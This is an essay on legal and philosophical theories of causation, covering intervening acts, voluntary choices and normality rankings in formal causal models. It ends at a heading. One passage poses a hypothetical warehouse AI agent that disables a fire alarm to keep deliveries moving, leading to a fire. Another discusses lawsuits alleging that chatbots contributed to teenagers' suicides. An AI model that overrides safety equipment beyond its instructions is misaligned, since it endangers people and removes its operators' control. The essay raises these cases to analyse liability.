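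Hart and Honoré's answer starts from simple cases of responsibility, such as "He pushed it" or "He broke it". *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward, 2014) quotes a passage in which they call "He did it" the most fundamental case. On their account, we say that someone *caused* a harm when we can treat the harm as a longer-range version of something he simply did. If A's cigarette burns the forest with the help of dry bracken and a breeze, we can still see the fire as an extension of A's act. Once B pours petrol, we can't, because burning the forest is something B did.

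This is a view about agency, and counting how often people pour petrol could not establish it. It also explains why B's act breaks the chain and the breeze doesn't, even when the two are equally likely. A breeze doesn't act as a person does, so there is no second act to compete with A's.

Steward points out that Hart and Honoré gave no argument for distinguishing simple doings from causings, and that many philosophers now think all action is causing. She suggests that their views fit better with agent causation, the idea that people, as well as events, can be causes. But they also held that every causal claim must fall under some general principle about what follows what. It is hard to see how a person could fall under such a principle, and Steward thinks Hart and Honoré would have done better to drop the requirement.

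The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams defended the rule in a 1989 article, calling it the autonomy doctrine. It holds that the last person to exercise autonomy bears responsibility for the result, along with any accomplices. You may urge me to do something, pay me for it and make it much more likely that I will, but on his view you do not cause my act in the way that a hot stove causes water to boil. Williams thought the law of accomplices proved his point, because if persuading someone to commit a crime counted as causing it, the persuader would be a principal offender, and the law would not have needed a separate category for people who encourage or help.

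That category mattered in *Kennedy*. As *Causing trouble* notes, taking heroin was not itself a crime in Britain, so Bosque had committed no offence in which Kennedy could have been an accomplice. Where drug use is a crime, a supplier on the same facts could be guilty of assisting an offence, which might support a manslaughter conviction.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* denies that the law of accomplices proves anything about causation. An accomplice's encouragement may well be a cause of the crime, and the special rules may exist to define and limit his responsibility for it. The article prefers the view of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought one person can cause another's voluntary act. Feinberg held that the more expectable a human reaction is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the chain. He also considered how strong a stimulus the earlier person supplied, since an act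 that took very little to provoke mostly reflects the actor's own character, while an act provoked by something that would have moved almost anyone is attributable to the earlier person as well.

The article applies this to *Wallace*, in which a woman attacked and catastrophically injured a former partner. He endured long treatment until doctors ruled out the recovery he had hoped for, then asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His request was considered and repeated, so it looks like a clear break in the chain on Hart and Honoré's formula. On Feinberg's view it is almost the opposite, because only the extreme harm she had done led him to make it. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to a jury and told the trial judge to ask whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not find that she had caused his death, and convicted her of causing grievous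 bodily harm with intent.

Feinberg's principle fits *Pagett* and *Empress Car* better than the "free, deliberate and informed" formula does, because people under fire predictably shoot back and vandals predictably open unlocked taps. But it fits *Kennedy* badly, since hardly any reaction is more predictable than Bosque's. The Lords could reach their answer only by treating his choice as his own, however predictable it was. Defending *Kennedy* therefore requires something like the autonomy doctrine, though readers who think the supplier should have been held liable for the death have a reason to prefer Feinberg's principle.

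### Moore's objection

The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that no difference in causal relations underlies the rule. According to *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee, 2013), Moore starts from the idea that if the law uses causal concepts to decide who is liable, those concepts ought to refer to a relation that exists independently of what anyone thinks. The distinction between intervening causes and other causes then makes sense only if it matches some difference in that relation, and Moore finds none. B's decision to pour petrol is an event like any other, and the fire that A started was one of its causes. A's cigarette helped destroy the forest through B's decision, just as it would have through the breeze.

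Even if a free choice had no prior causes, so that B really did start something new, the fire would still depend on C. In F = min(C, P), that dependence holds whatever determines P, because B's petrol would have been harmless without flames to pour it on.

In any case, Williams doesn't make this reply. His claim is about whom we should hold responsible. He says the autonomy doctrine is not "a scientific theory about the universe", and he accepts that people can study the causes of human behaviour and that judges can consider those causes in sentencing. So he could accept Moore's point about causal relations and still keep the rule, if he stopped presenting it as a discovery about what caused what.

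One relevant causal difference between the two acts may be how robustly each is linked to the fire. A causal relation is *robust* when it would have held even if many other conditions had been different, and *sensitive* when it needed an unlikely combination of them. If B's petrol can had been empty, he might have fetched another or used matches, so the link between his decision and the fire is fairly robust. The link between A's cigarette and the fire is sensitive because it depended on B turning up. Summers reports that some legal scholars think this could explain why deliberate interventions matter so much, although he notes they rely only on their own intuitions about common sense.

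I doubt that robustness can explain the whole rule. A's link to the fire is also sensitive when it needs a breeze at the right moment, yet A is still the cause. In *Kennedy*, the step from handing over the syringe to the injection was not sensitive at all, yet the injection broke the chain. Moore's objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that the rule simply reports causal facts. Hart and Honoré then face the same difficulty that prescriptive norms raised. If a later choice breaks the chain because we regard the chooser as answerable for the result, then saying who caused the result already includes part of the judgment about responsibility.

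### Chatbots and their users' own acts

Makers of AI products now raise versions of the argument that failed in *Empress Car* and succeeded in *Kennedy*. Two American lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. English decisions do not bind American courts, which have their own cases on suicide, but those courts face the same questions.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

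In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT's responses contributed to his death and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm, at least in part, to his misuse of the product. It said its terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safety measures.

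If "misuse" in such a defence means that the use was unforeseeable, the argument is about abnormality, and evidence about how often people talk to chatbots while in distress would be relevant. If it means that the user broke the terms, the argument relies on a prescriptive norm that the company wrote itself. If it means that the death was the user's own act, the argument depends on the voluntary-act principle. Breaking a company's terms does not make an act free or informed, so proving a breach would not be enough to show that the user's choice broke the chain.

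The voluntary-act argument looks weak for a young person in distress under the conditions that English courts and Hart and Honoré describe. Lord Bingham made an express exception for the young and the vulnerable. To break the chain, the later actor must also have a motive that the defendant did not supply, and these families and companies dispute whether the chatbot strengthened the user's intention. If a court held that the company had a duty to guard against self-harm, like the duty the police had in *Reeves*, even a fully voluntary act would not break the chain. The company would have a much better argument if an adult user asked for dangerous information and then attacked someone, although a court that followed Feinberg would still ask how expectable the attack was.

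### Could an AI agent's own act break the chain?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or running programs. Suppose a company deploys one to manage a warehouse, and the agent disables a fire alarm because the alarm keeps interrupting deliveries. A fire later destroys the building. The company might say that it never told the agent to touch the alarm, and that the agent's own act was the cause.

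This argument fails under Hart and Honoré's formula because the intervention has to come from "a second person". One could relax that requirement and consider each of the formula's adjectives in turn. The agent may have had accurate information about what the alarm was for. It acted deliberately in a thin sense, since it selected the action as a means to a goal. But the company gave it the goal of making deliveries, so it had no independent motive of the kind that courts look for. It is also not a responsible agent in the legal sense, because no court can punish it or order it to pay.

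A voluntary act can break the chain even when that leaves nobody to punish or sue. In *Kennedy* the dead man's own act broke the chain, and nobody else was guilty of killing him. The Lords accepted that result because they thought the law should treat an informed adult's choice as his own. To give an AI agent's act the same effect, a court would need to regard the agent as someone whose choices deserve that treatment. Nothing in these cases supports doing so, and it would let a company escape liability by giving its software more discretion.

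If the AI agent's act is not a voluntary intervention, a court can treat it much as it treats the breeze or the lightning, and whether it breaks the causal chain would then depend entirely on whether it was abnormal. A company that knew its agents sometimes disabled equipment to finish a task could not easily call the act extraordinary, though a company would have a better case if no test had ever revealed the behavior. The court would still need to decide whether to compare the act with what such systems usually do or with what they are supposed to do.

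## Normality rankings in formal causal models

A warehouse agent's act may look extraordinary or ordinary depending on whether a court compares it with what such systems usually do or with what they should do. The causal models described so far include neither standard. Their equations show only which variables depend on which others, so in F = min(L, M, O) the oxygen meets every condition for being a cause that the match meets. From 2004 onwards, several philosophers and computer scientists tried to fix this by adding information about what is normal to the models.

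### Why the equations are not enough

*Graded Causation and Defaults* gives two reasons for adding normality rankings to causal models. One is the problem of isomorphism, which is that two stories can have the same equations, once we relabel the variables, even though people judge them differently. A definition of cause that uses only the equations must give the same verdict for both.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, one of the paper's authors, had earlier supplied an example. An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind at the last moment and leaves the victim's coffee alone. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Let N be 1 if the assassin does *not* poison the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and V be 1 if the victim survives:

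V = max(N, B)

This is the equation for the dry forest, with survival in place of the fire. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival, since there was no poison for it to neutralise. But if the match and the lightning each count as a cause of the fire (or as part of a cause, under Halpern's modified definition), the antidote has to count in the same way.

A more detailed model can sometimes solve the problem without appealing to normality. Suppose we add a variable R for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, with R = min(1 − N, B) and V = max(N, R). R is 0 in the actual situation, and the antidote is no longer a cause, for much the same reason that Paula's poison was not a cause of Victoria's death. Halpern and Hitchcock call this arguably the better treatment of the case. But adding detail can't distinguish the match from the oxygen, because each is a but-for cause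 of the fire.

The other reason is the problem of disagreement. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. Philosophers who agree on these facts still disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers was a cause of their death. A definition that gives one verdict for each set of equations can't represent all their views.

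### Defaults, typicality and norms

*Graded Causation and Defaults* distinguishes three ideas that are easy to confuse. A *default* is what we assume when we have no further information. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we drop the assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A *typical* feature of a kind of thing is both characteristic of that kind and common in it. *Normal* can refer to a descriptive norm or a prescriptive one. The paper counts moral rules, laws and company policies as prescriptive norms. It also includes norms of proper functioning, such as how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work, which are standards but not moral ones.

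Halpern and Hitchcock think people often substitute one kind of norm for another. Most of us are bad at statistics, so we may work out what people will probably do by asking what they ought to do. Substituting norms can lead to mistakes. Schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if writing with the left hand were wrong because most people are right-handed.

In their formal work, the two authors call the values of single variables typical or atypical, and whole situations more or less normal. They leave open which kind of norm makes a value typical, so anyone applying the theory must first settle the question that divided Stapleton from Hart and Honoré, whether "abnormal" means unusual or forbidden.

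### From default values to ranked worlds

The earliest proposals worked with single variables. In papers published between 2004 and 2007, Hitchcock, Ned Hall and Peter Menzies distinguished default values or behaviour from deviations. In one version, the default is whatever a system does when nothing disturbs it, as a moving body in Newtonian physics continues at the same speed in a straight line.

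*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) ranks whole worlds by normality, where a world is an assignment of values to the model's variables. The most normal worlds have rank 0, and stranger worlds have higher ranks. An event counts as a cause only if the alternative that shows the outcome's dependence on it holds in some world at least as normal as the actual one.

The idea came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it and leave the routine parts alone. Halpern gives the example of a man who always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. He would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic.

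One might try to get the same effect by declaring certain alternatives too far-fetched to consider, as Halpern and Pearl had done in 2005. Halpern's hospital example shows why a fixed list of far-fetched alternatives doesn't work. Billy is ill, the hospital has 100 doctors, and only the first is assigned to him. None of them treats him, so he stays ill. His illness depends on the first doctor's failure to treat him, but equally on the failure of each of the other 99. We can't call it far-fetched in general for the 37th doctor to treat Billy, because on a day when she *is* assigned to him, her failure to do so would be a cause. Halpern's ranking handles this as follows:

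- Rank 0: no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

The actual world has rank 2. The first doctor's omission is a cause because the world in which she does her job has rank 1, but the 37th doctor's omission is not, because the world in which she steps in has rank 3.

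Halpern considered requiring the alternative to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but decided against it because of how it would treat votes in an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, we want to say that each of the six votes was a cause. But if every pattern of votes is equally normal, no alternative is strictly more normal than what happened, so none of the votes would be a cause. He therefore required only that the alternative be at least as normal as the actual world.

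Allowing ties creates a problem for the poisoned coffee example. Halpern gives rank 0 to coffee with nothing in it, rank 1 to coffee with either poison or antidote, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He writes that the antidote isn't a cause of survival because the world with only poison is less normal than the actual world, which has only antidote. But both worlds have rank 1, so the antidote isn't excluded as a cause when ties are allowed. To exclude it, he would have to rank poison alone as less normal than antidote alone. In their joint paper, Halpern and Hitchcock say that such an ordering "does not seem so natural", and they abandon numerical ranks.

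### The extended causal model

*Graded Causation and Defaults* ranks worlds by normality using a partial preorder, ≽, instead of numbers. "s ≽ t" means that world s is at least as normal as world t, and "s ≻ t" means that s is strictly more normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ≽ t and t ≽ r, then s ≽ r. The order is *partial* because two worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither s ≽ t nor t ≽ s holds, whereas both hold when the worlds are equally normal.

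An *extended causal model* is a causal model together with a normality order on worlds. The equations alone determine what would happen under an intervention, and the order restricts which of the resulting worlds can serve as witnesses.

The paper builds on the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which differs from the modified definition in what one may hold fixed. It divides the model's internal variables into a group Z, which contains the candidate cause X and the path from X to the outcome, and a group W with all the rest. X = x is a cause of φ if both happened, if X is minimal, and if there are values x′ and w such that:

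(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

(b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values

Condition (a) is the but-for test, except that the variables in W may take values they did not actually have. Condition (b) limits that freedom by requiring that the outcome still happens when X keeps its actual value, no matter which of the changes to W we make or which parts of the path we hold at their actual values.

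The new clause concerns the witness world in (a). Let s be the world that results from setting X to x′ and W to w, and let s₀ be the actual world. X = x is a cause only if some such s also satisfies

s ≽ s₀

Under this clause, the normality ranking can disqualify a single event that meets the 2005 definition of a cause, but it can't make an event that fails the definition a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade the causes that remain. An event may have several witnesses, and they grade it by the most normal one. They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause when its best witness is more normal than its rivals' best witnesses. On this account, when people speak of "the" cause, they mean the one with the highest grade.

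In most examples, the order on worlds comes from judgments about single variables. If some variables have more typical values in world s than in world t, and none has a less typical value, then s is more normal than t, written s ≻ t. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. It also counts as typical for a variable to obey its equation.

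In the damp forest, fire requires both lightning and a match, so F = min(L, M). The match's witness is a world with lightning, no match and no fire. The lightning's witness is a world with a match, no lightning and no fire. If arson and lightning are both atypical, both witnesses are more normal than the actual world, and both events are causes. If arson also departs further from the norm than lightning, because it is a crime, then a world with lightning alone is more normal than a world with arson alone, and the arsonist's match is the better cause. If we instead judged normality by frequency, and arson were more common there than lightning, the lightning would be the better cause.

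### Oxygen in a room and in a laboratory

To isolate the oxygen, leave out the lightning:

F = min(M, O)

M is 1 if someone lights a match, O is 1 if there is oxygen, and F is 1 if there is a fire. We write each world as a triple (M, O, F). The actual world is (1, 1, 1). The witness for the match as a cause of the fire is (0, 1, 0), and the witness for the oxygen is (1, 0, 0).

In an ordinary room, oxygen is typical and a lit match is not. This gives

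(0, 1, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 0)

The match's witness is more normal than the actual world, so the match is a cause. The oxygen's witness is less normal than the actual world, so the oxygen isn't a cause, not even one with a low grade. The ranking therefore distinguishes causes from mere conditions. Without it, Halpern's modified definition could do so only if the modeller left oxygen out of the model.

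In Hart and Honoré's laboratory, where the staff keep oxygen out, O = 0 is typical. The world (1, 0, 0) is now more normal than the actual one, so the oxygen becomes a cause, although the equation is the same. If lit matches are atypical in the laboratory too, (0, 1, 0) is also more normal than the actual world, and the match is a cause as well. The match stops being a cause only if sparks are part of the laboratory's routine, which may be why the staff exclude oxygen.

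| Setting | Typical values | Match's witness (0, 1, 0) | Oxygen's witness (1, 0, 0) | Causes of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | no match, oxygen | more normal than actual | less normal | match |
| Laboratory, sparks rare | no match, no oxygen | more normal | more normal | match and oxygen |
| Laboratory, sparks routine | match, no oxygen | less normal | more normal | oxygen |

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still be the main cause in the laboratory, because lighting it is a change, whereas the oxygen was already there. Someone who agrees can treat the state of the laboratory just before the fire as the default, which restores the ranking used for the ordinary room. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this alternative. They say they want a framework flexible enough to represent such views and are not trying to find the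 right ranking.

One of the paper's referees noticed that the new clause seems to prevent any typical event from being a cause if its absence would be atypical. Lipton's example of sunlight warming a rock is such a case. The only witness is a world where the sun doesn't shine on the rock and the rock stays cold. If sunshine is typical where the rock is, this world is less normal than the actual one, so the clause implies that the sunlight didn't cause the warmth.

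Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a dam holds after abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding appears not to be a cause of the town's escape. They reply that what is typical for a dam may depend on the rain, and that it wouldn't be atypical for a dam to break in rain that heavy. This seems right about the dam but doesn't help with the rock, since nothing about the day makes an absence of sunlight less strange. A theorist could avoid the problem by dropping the new clause and keeping only the grades. The sunlight would then be the only cause in the rock case, and so the best one, but the oxygen in an ordinary room would again be a cause, though a poor one.

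### The unwatered flowers

For the flowers, let H be 1 if the weather is hot, N be 1 if the neighbour waters them and D be 1 if they die:

D = H × (1 − N)

The flowers die only if it is hot and nobody waters them. The triple (H, N, D) describes a world, where H is 1 if the week is hot, N is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D is 1 if they die. The actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), a cool week in which the flowers survive without being watered. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), a hot week in which she waters them and they survive.

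Suppose first that she never promised anything. People don't typically water other people's flowers, so

(0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0)

The heat is a cause and her omission is not. The same goes for everyone else in the street.

If she promised to water them, keeping the promise becomes the typical value of N, and (1, 1, 0) now ranks above the actual world. Her omission is then a cause, while the omissions of the neighbours who promised nothing still are not. The heat remains a cause, and the general guidelines don't settle which is the better cause, because each witness is more typical than the other in one respect and less typical in another. But if it is always hot there in August, H = 1 is typical and the broken promise is the only cause. Dray's example of the hurricanes works the same way.

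The same three worlds can represent the philosophers' disagreement. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes, so we can represent them as always using the first ranking, whether or not there was a promise. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. For them, (1, 1, 0) is at least as normal as the actual world but much less normal than (0, 0, 0), so the omission is a cause of a lower grade than the heat. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes, which we can represent by making the two witnesses equally or almost equally normal. All the other neighbours are then causes too. Sarah McGrath holds that whether an omission is a cause depends on what the neighbour was supposed to do, so her ranking depends on whether there was a promise.

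This locates the disagreement neatly, but I doubt that Beebee or Moore would accept it as a description of their view. They deny that an absence can stand in a causal relation, which is a claim about causation and has little to do with what is normal. The first ranking therefore reproduces their verdicts but not their reasons. Applying it also requires a way to tell absences from positive events. If someone survives a gas attack by holding her breath, we can't rank this as typical or atypical until we decide whether she did something or merely failed to breathe.

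Livengood also raised the case of a homeowner who asks a neighbour to water the flowers, though everyone knows the neighbour is unreliable. When she doesn't water them, she violates a prescriptive norm, but everyone expected it. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that she may be no less blameworthy than a reliable neighbour would be, but that people would call her less of a cause, because some of the causal responsibility would shift to the homeowner who chose her. They say that finding the right ranking here takes both experiments and moral argument. The answer matters for law because, if their guess is right, a person could become less of a cause of harm by getting a reputation for carelessness.

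The method also requires that we can tell whether someone broke a norm before we know what she caused. A promise to water flowers meets this condition, but a rule such as "don't cause problems" doesn't, because we would have to know what she caused before we could rank the worlds.

### A deliberate act as an abnormal one

Halpern and Hitchcock apply the same method to Hart and Honoré's other principle. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously. The example is loosely based on a 1910 American case, *Watson v. Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad*.

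The model has six variables. AN is 1 if Anne is negligent, and AS is 1 if she spills the petrol. BC is 1 if Bob is careless (he doesn't notice the petrol), BM if he is malicious, and BT if he throws the cigarette. F is 1 if there is a fire.

AS = AN

BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)

F = min(AS, BT)

Bob throws the cigarette if he is careless, if he is malicious, or if there is no spill to worry about.

The ranking comes from the criminal law's scale of guilty states of mind, which runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intention. It treats worse states of mind as less typical. The paper ranks the three faults, from least to most atypical, as Bob's carelessness, Anne's negligence and Bob's malice.

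In the first case, Bob is careless. Anne's witness is a world in which she is careful and spills nothing, so Bob's carelessly thrown cigarette does no harm. Bob's witness is a world in which Anne is still negligent, but he notices the petrol and keeps his cigarette. Both witnesses are more normal than the actual world, which contains both faults, so both faults are causes. Anne's witness, where the only fault is Bob's carelessness, is more normal than Bob's, where the only fault is Anne's negligence, so Anne is the better cause.

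When Bob is malicious, Anne's witness contains his malice, while Bob's witness still contains only her negligence. Bob's witness is now the more normal world, so he is the better cause. Anne's conduct is the same in both stories, but she now ranks second instead of first because Bob's state of mind has changed.

Because the scale is prescriptive, this method also handles the weekend petrol-pourers, who were a problem for a purely statistical account of the bracken fire. B's act would be common, but it could still rank low because it is criminal. The method also fits *R v Pagett*. If the officers were doing their duty, as the Court of Appeal held, their shots are typical in the prescriptive sense, and the gunman remains the cause without our having to claim that the shots weren't free acts.

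However, the model doesn't reproduce the rule that a malicious act breaks the chain. When Bob is malicious, Anne is still a cause in the model, though a worse one, whereas under the legal rule she is not a cause. Adjusting Bob's place in the ranking doesn't change this, because we decide whether Anne's negligence is a cause by comparing her witness with the actual world, and Bob is equally malicious in both. The two worlds differ only in Anne's conduct and its effects, so to disqualify her we would have to rank a careful Anne as less normal than a careless one. A court could recognise only the best cause, but it would then have to excuse careless Bob in the first story.

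*R v Kennedy (No 2)* creates a worse difficulty, because the intervening act was free without being malicious or surprising. Let K be 1 if Kennedy hands over the syringe, I be 1 if Bosque is willing to inject himself and D be 1 if he dies, so that D = min(K, I). Supplying heroin is a crime, so K = 1 is atypical. A man who has asked for heroin typically uses it, and doing so was not a crime, so I = 1 is typical. This is the same ranking as in the ordinary room, with Kennedy's act in place of the match and Bosque's choice in place of the oxygen. It makes Kennedy the cause of the death and Bosque's decision a mere condition, which is the opposite of what the House of Lords held. Declaring every free and informed act atypical would not solve the problem, because "atypical" would then be another word for "voluntary", and Kennedy would still be a cause.

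So the ranking captures the part of the rule about wrongdoing but not the part about freedom. We should expect roughly this if Hart and Honoré were right that abnormality and voluntary action are separate principles.

### Why this result depends on the underlying definition

Halpern and Hitchcock think the normality ranking would work similarly with many other definitions of actual cause. In a footnote, they name one likely exception, the treatment of Anne and Bob.

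Anne's grade falls because her witness contains Bob's malice. A better witness would be a world where Anne is careful and Bob, who is neither malicious nor careless, throws his cigarette because there is no petrol on the ground. Nobody in that world has done anything wrong. If it could serve as Anne's witness, her negligence would be the better cause even with a malicious Bob, and the result would no longer hold.

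To reach this world we put BM and BT in W, set BM to 0 and hold BT at 1. There is no fire, so condition (a) is satisfied. Condition (b) requires the fire to come back when we restore Anne's negligence. With both changes in place it does, because there is petrol on the ground and Bob throws the cigarette. But (b) also has to hold if we make only some of the changes. If we remove Bob's malice and let BT follow its equation, Bob is neither malicious nor careless, so he sees the petrol and doesn't throw the cigarette. There is then no fire, so the proposed witness fails.

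The original 2001 definition tested only the full set of changes and would have allowed this witness. Halpern and Pearl tightened the condition because of an unrelated example. In Halpern's description, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 definition made A's loading of B's gun a cause of death, because one could imagine B shooting and C not shooting. Testing the changes separately rules out the loading as a cause. The modified definition also excludes Anne's better witness, and does so more simply, because it never allows us to set BM to a value it didn't have.

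The modified definition causes problems elsewhere, though. *Graded Causation and Defaults* uses the ranking to explain why causation seems to weaken along a chain. In a story the paper links to *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877), someone lights a match on a ship, igniting a cask of rum and burning the ship. The insurers at Lloyd's lose a fortune, and a ruined and mentally unstable executive then kills himself. The match led to the suicide only because there was rum nearby, more fuel near the rum, a policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive. These conditions are all atypical, and the match's witness must include all of them. The witness for Lloyd's loss needs only the unstable executive, so the loss is a much better cause of the suicide than the match.

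That witness is a world in which Lloyd's loses nothing because nobody lit a match and there was no rum. The 2005 definition lets us construct it by giving those variables new values. Under the newer, modified definition, they must keep their actual values, so in the only available witness the insured ship burns but Lloyd's loses nothing, which violates the equation for the loss. If it is typical for variables to obey their equations, this witness is less normal than what happened, and the loss no longer counts as a cause of the suicide. The ranking therefore can't be used with the modified definition without further changes.

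### Incomparable worlds and misleading rankings

The partial order handles the unneeded antidote better than the 2008 numbers do. Assume that people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The actual world has antidote but no poison, and the witness has poison but no antidote. Each is more typical than the other in one respect, so they are incomparable. The clause requires a witness at least as normal as the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, and the victim's survival has no cause in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive, and people seldom look for a cause when someone drinks a cup of coffee and survives.

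Another of Hitchcock's examples shows how easy it is to get the ranking wrong. Two bodyguards want to look like heroes. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second waits until the antidote is in before adding poison. The victim lives. Most people deny that the antidote saved him, since there would have been no poison without it. With A for the antidote, P for the poison and V for survival, the equations are P = A and V = max(A, 1 − P). After relabelling, these are the equations of an ordinary preemption case, in which an assassin poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned. In that case, everybody agrees that the assassin caused the death.

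If we rank the poison by itself and assume, as seems natural, that adding nothing to a drink is typical, then the antidote's witness, in which there is poison and no antidote, is more normal than the actual world, and the antidote wrongly counts as a cause. We have to rank the ways in which P can depend on A instead. In this story the second bodyguard adds poison only after the antidote, which is fraud, while in the witness he adds it without the antidote, which is murder. Murder is less typical than fraud, so the witness is no longer at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

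The answer is plausible, but the modeller reached it after a natural ranking gave the wrong answer. Such examples are weaker evidence for the theory, because a ranking supports a verdict only if we have some reason for the ranking other than the verdict itself.

### How anyone could hold such a ranking in mind

Ordinary people can use normality rankings only if the rankings are small enough to store. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, consider a doctor whose patient has a headache. She thinks about five yes-or-no variables: the headache, stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin and a blow to the head. These give 32 possible worlds, which she could put in strict order in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Storing one set of equations and one order would take nearly 200 bits. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ worlds, and nobody could store an arbitrary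 ranking of them.

Their solution borrows from Bayesian networks, which use a diagram to store a large probability distribution as many small tables. Each variable gets a table showing how plausible its values are, given the values of the few variables it directly depends on. These plausibilities need not be numbers, and two of them may be incomparable. Together, the tables generate an order on whole worlds.

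Two default rules shorten the tables further. *Normal Causality* makes it typical for each variable to obey its equation, unless someone states otherwise. *Minimality* leaves the plausibilities of different variables incomparable, unless someone compares them. With these rules, one equation and two comparisons are enough to order all eight worlds of the dry forest:

F = max(L, M)

no lightning is more plausible than lightning

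no match is more plausible than a match

We can also express the view that arson is a more serious departure from normality than lightning by ranking all four plausibilities in one order. From highest to lowest, they are no match, no lightning, lightning, and a match.

This also fits how lawyers argue. A prosecutor argues that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that a statute forbade lighting fires at that time of year, and that a forest fire was the expected result of such an act. Each argument concerns one variable rather than an order on worlds, and a defence lawyer can dispute each one separately.

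Franz Huber proposed simplifying the model further. He showed that if a ranking respects the equations, we can recover from it what would happen under different suppositions, so we don't need the equations as a separate part of the model. This is elegant, but it gives up the separation between equations and ranking that makes Halpern and Hitchcock's theory attractive. They admit that their version of actual causation is partly subjective and depends on values, but reply that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". The objective part is in the equations, which we can test by intervening. If we had to recover the equations from a ranking that also reflected laws and promises, it would be harder to separate facts about what burns from opinions about who behaved badly.

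Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens rewrote the theory in CP-logic, a formal language for causal laws that hold with some probability. They replaced the purely qualitative order with numbers and treated statistical and normative considerations separately. Probabilities let us compare worlds that a partial order leaves incomparable, such as a cool week without watering and a hot week with it. But weather records can supply only some of the numbers. We can measure how often people break promises, but that frequency doesn't determine how much weight to give to the fact that someone made a promise.

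### Recent definitions without a ranking

Neither the modified definition that Halpern and Pass restate in 2025 nor the more abstract definition they derive from it has a normality clause. But they do worry about far-fetched witnesses. Suppose Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause, because the bomb would not have exploded if he had entered the right code instead. Under one version of the abstract definition, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest world where he stays. If he doesn't know the code, running away is not a cause.

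A normality ranking could give the same answer, since guessing 100 digits correctly is extremely atypical. Halpern and Pass instead get it from the closeness of worlds, which philosophers already use to explain what "would have happened" means. They concede that their version does worse if the code has only one digit, where it seems that Bob should have stayed and tried.

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to the usual practice of testing definitions against often subjective intuitions about examples. He argues that knowing actual causes is useful because it helps people communicate and learn a causal model. On his definition, which requires no judgment about what is normal, X caused Y if Y depends on X in a suitably simplified version of the model. For example, when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can, we may delete the link from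 Billy's rock to the bottle, and whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's throw.

Woydt and colleagues' 2026 algorithm lists causes under the modified definition, again without a ranking. Three papers are too few to establish a trend, and none refutes Halpern and Hitchcock. But in the model F = min(M, O), the fire depends directly on the oxygen, so an unranked definition that accepts but-for dependence as sufficient puts the oxygen back among the causes. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to leave it out of the model or select among the causes afterwards.

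## How ordinary people's causal judgments respond to norms

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use the word "cause", and Halpern and Hitchcock left the task of finding the right normality ranking partly to experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story in which two factors lead to an outcome, then rate how far they agree that one of the factors caused it. That factor breaks a rule or is unusual in some versions of the story but not in others, while the outcome depends on the same factors in the same way in every version. If people judged causes by the equations alone, the ratings would not differ between versions.

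### The professor and the pens

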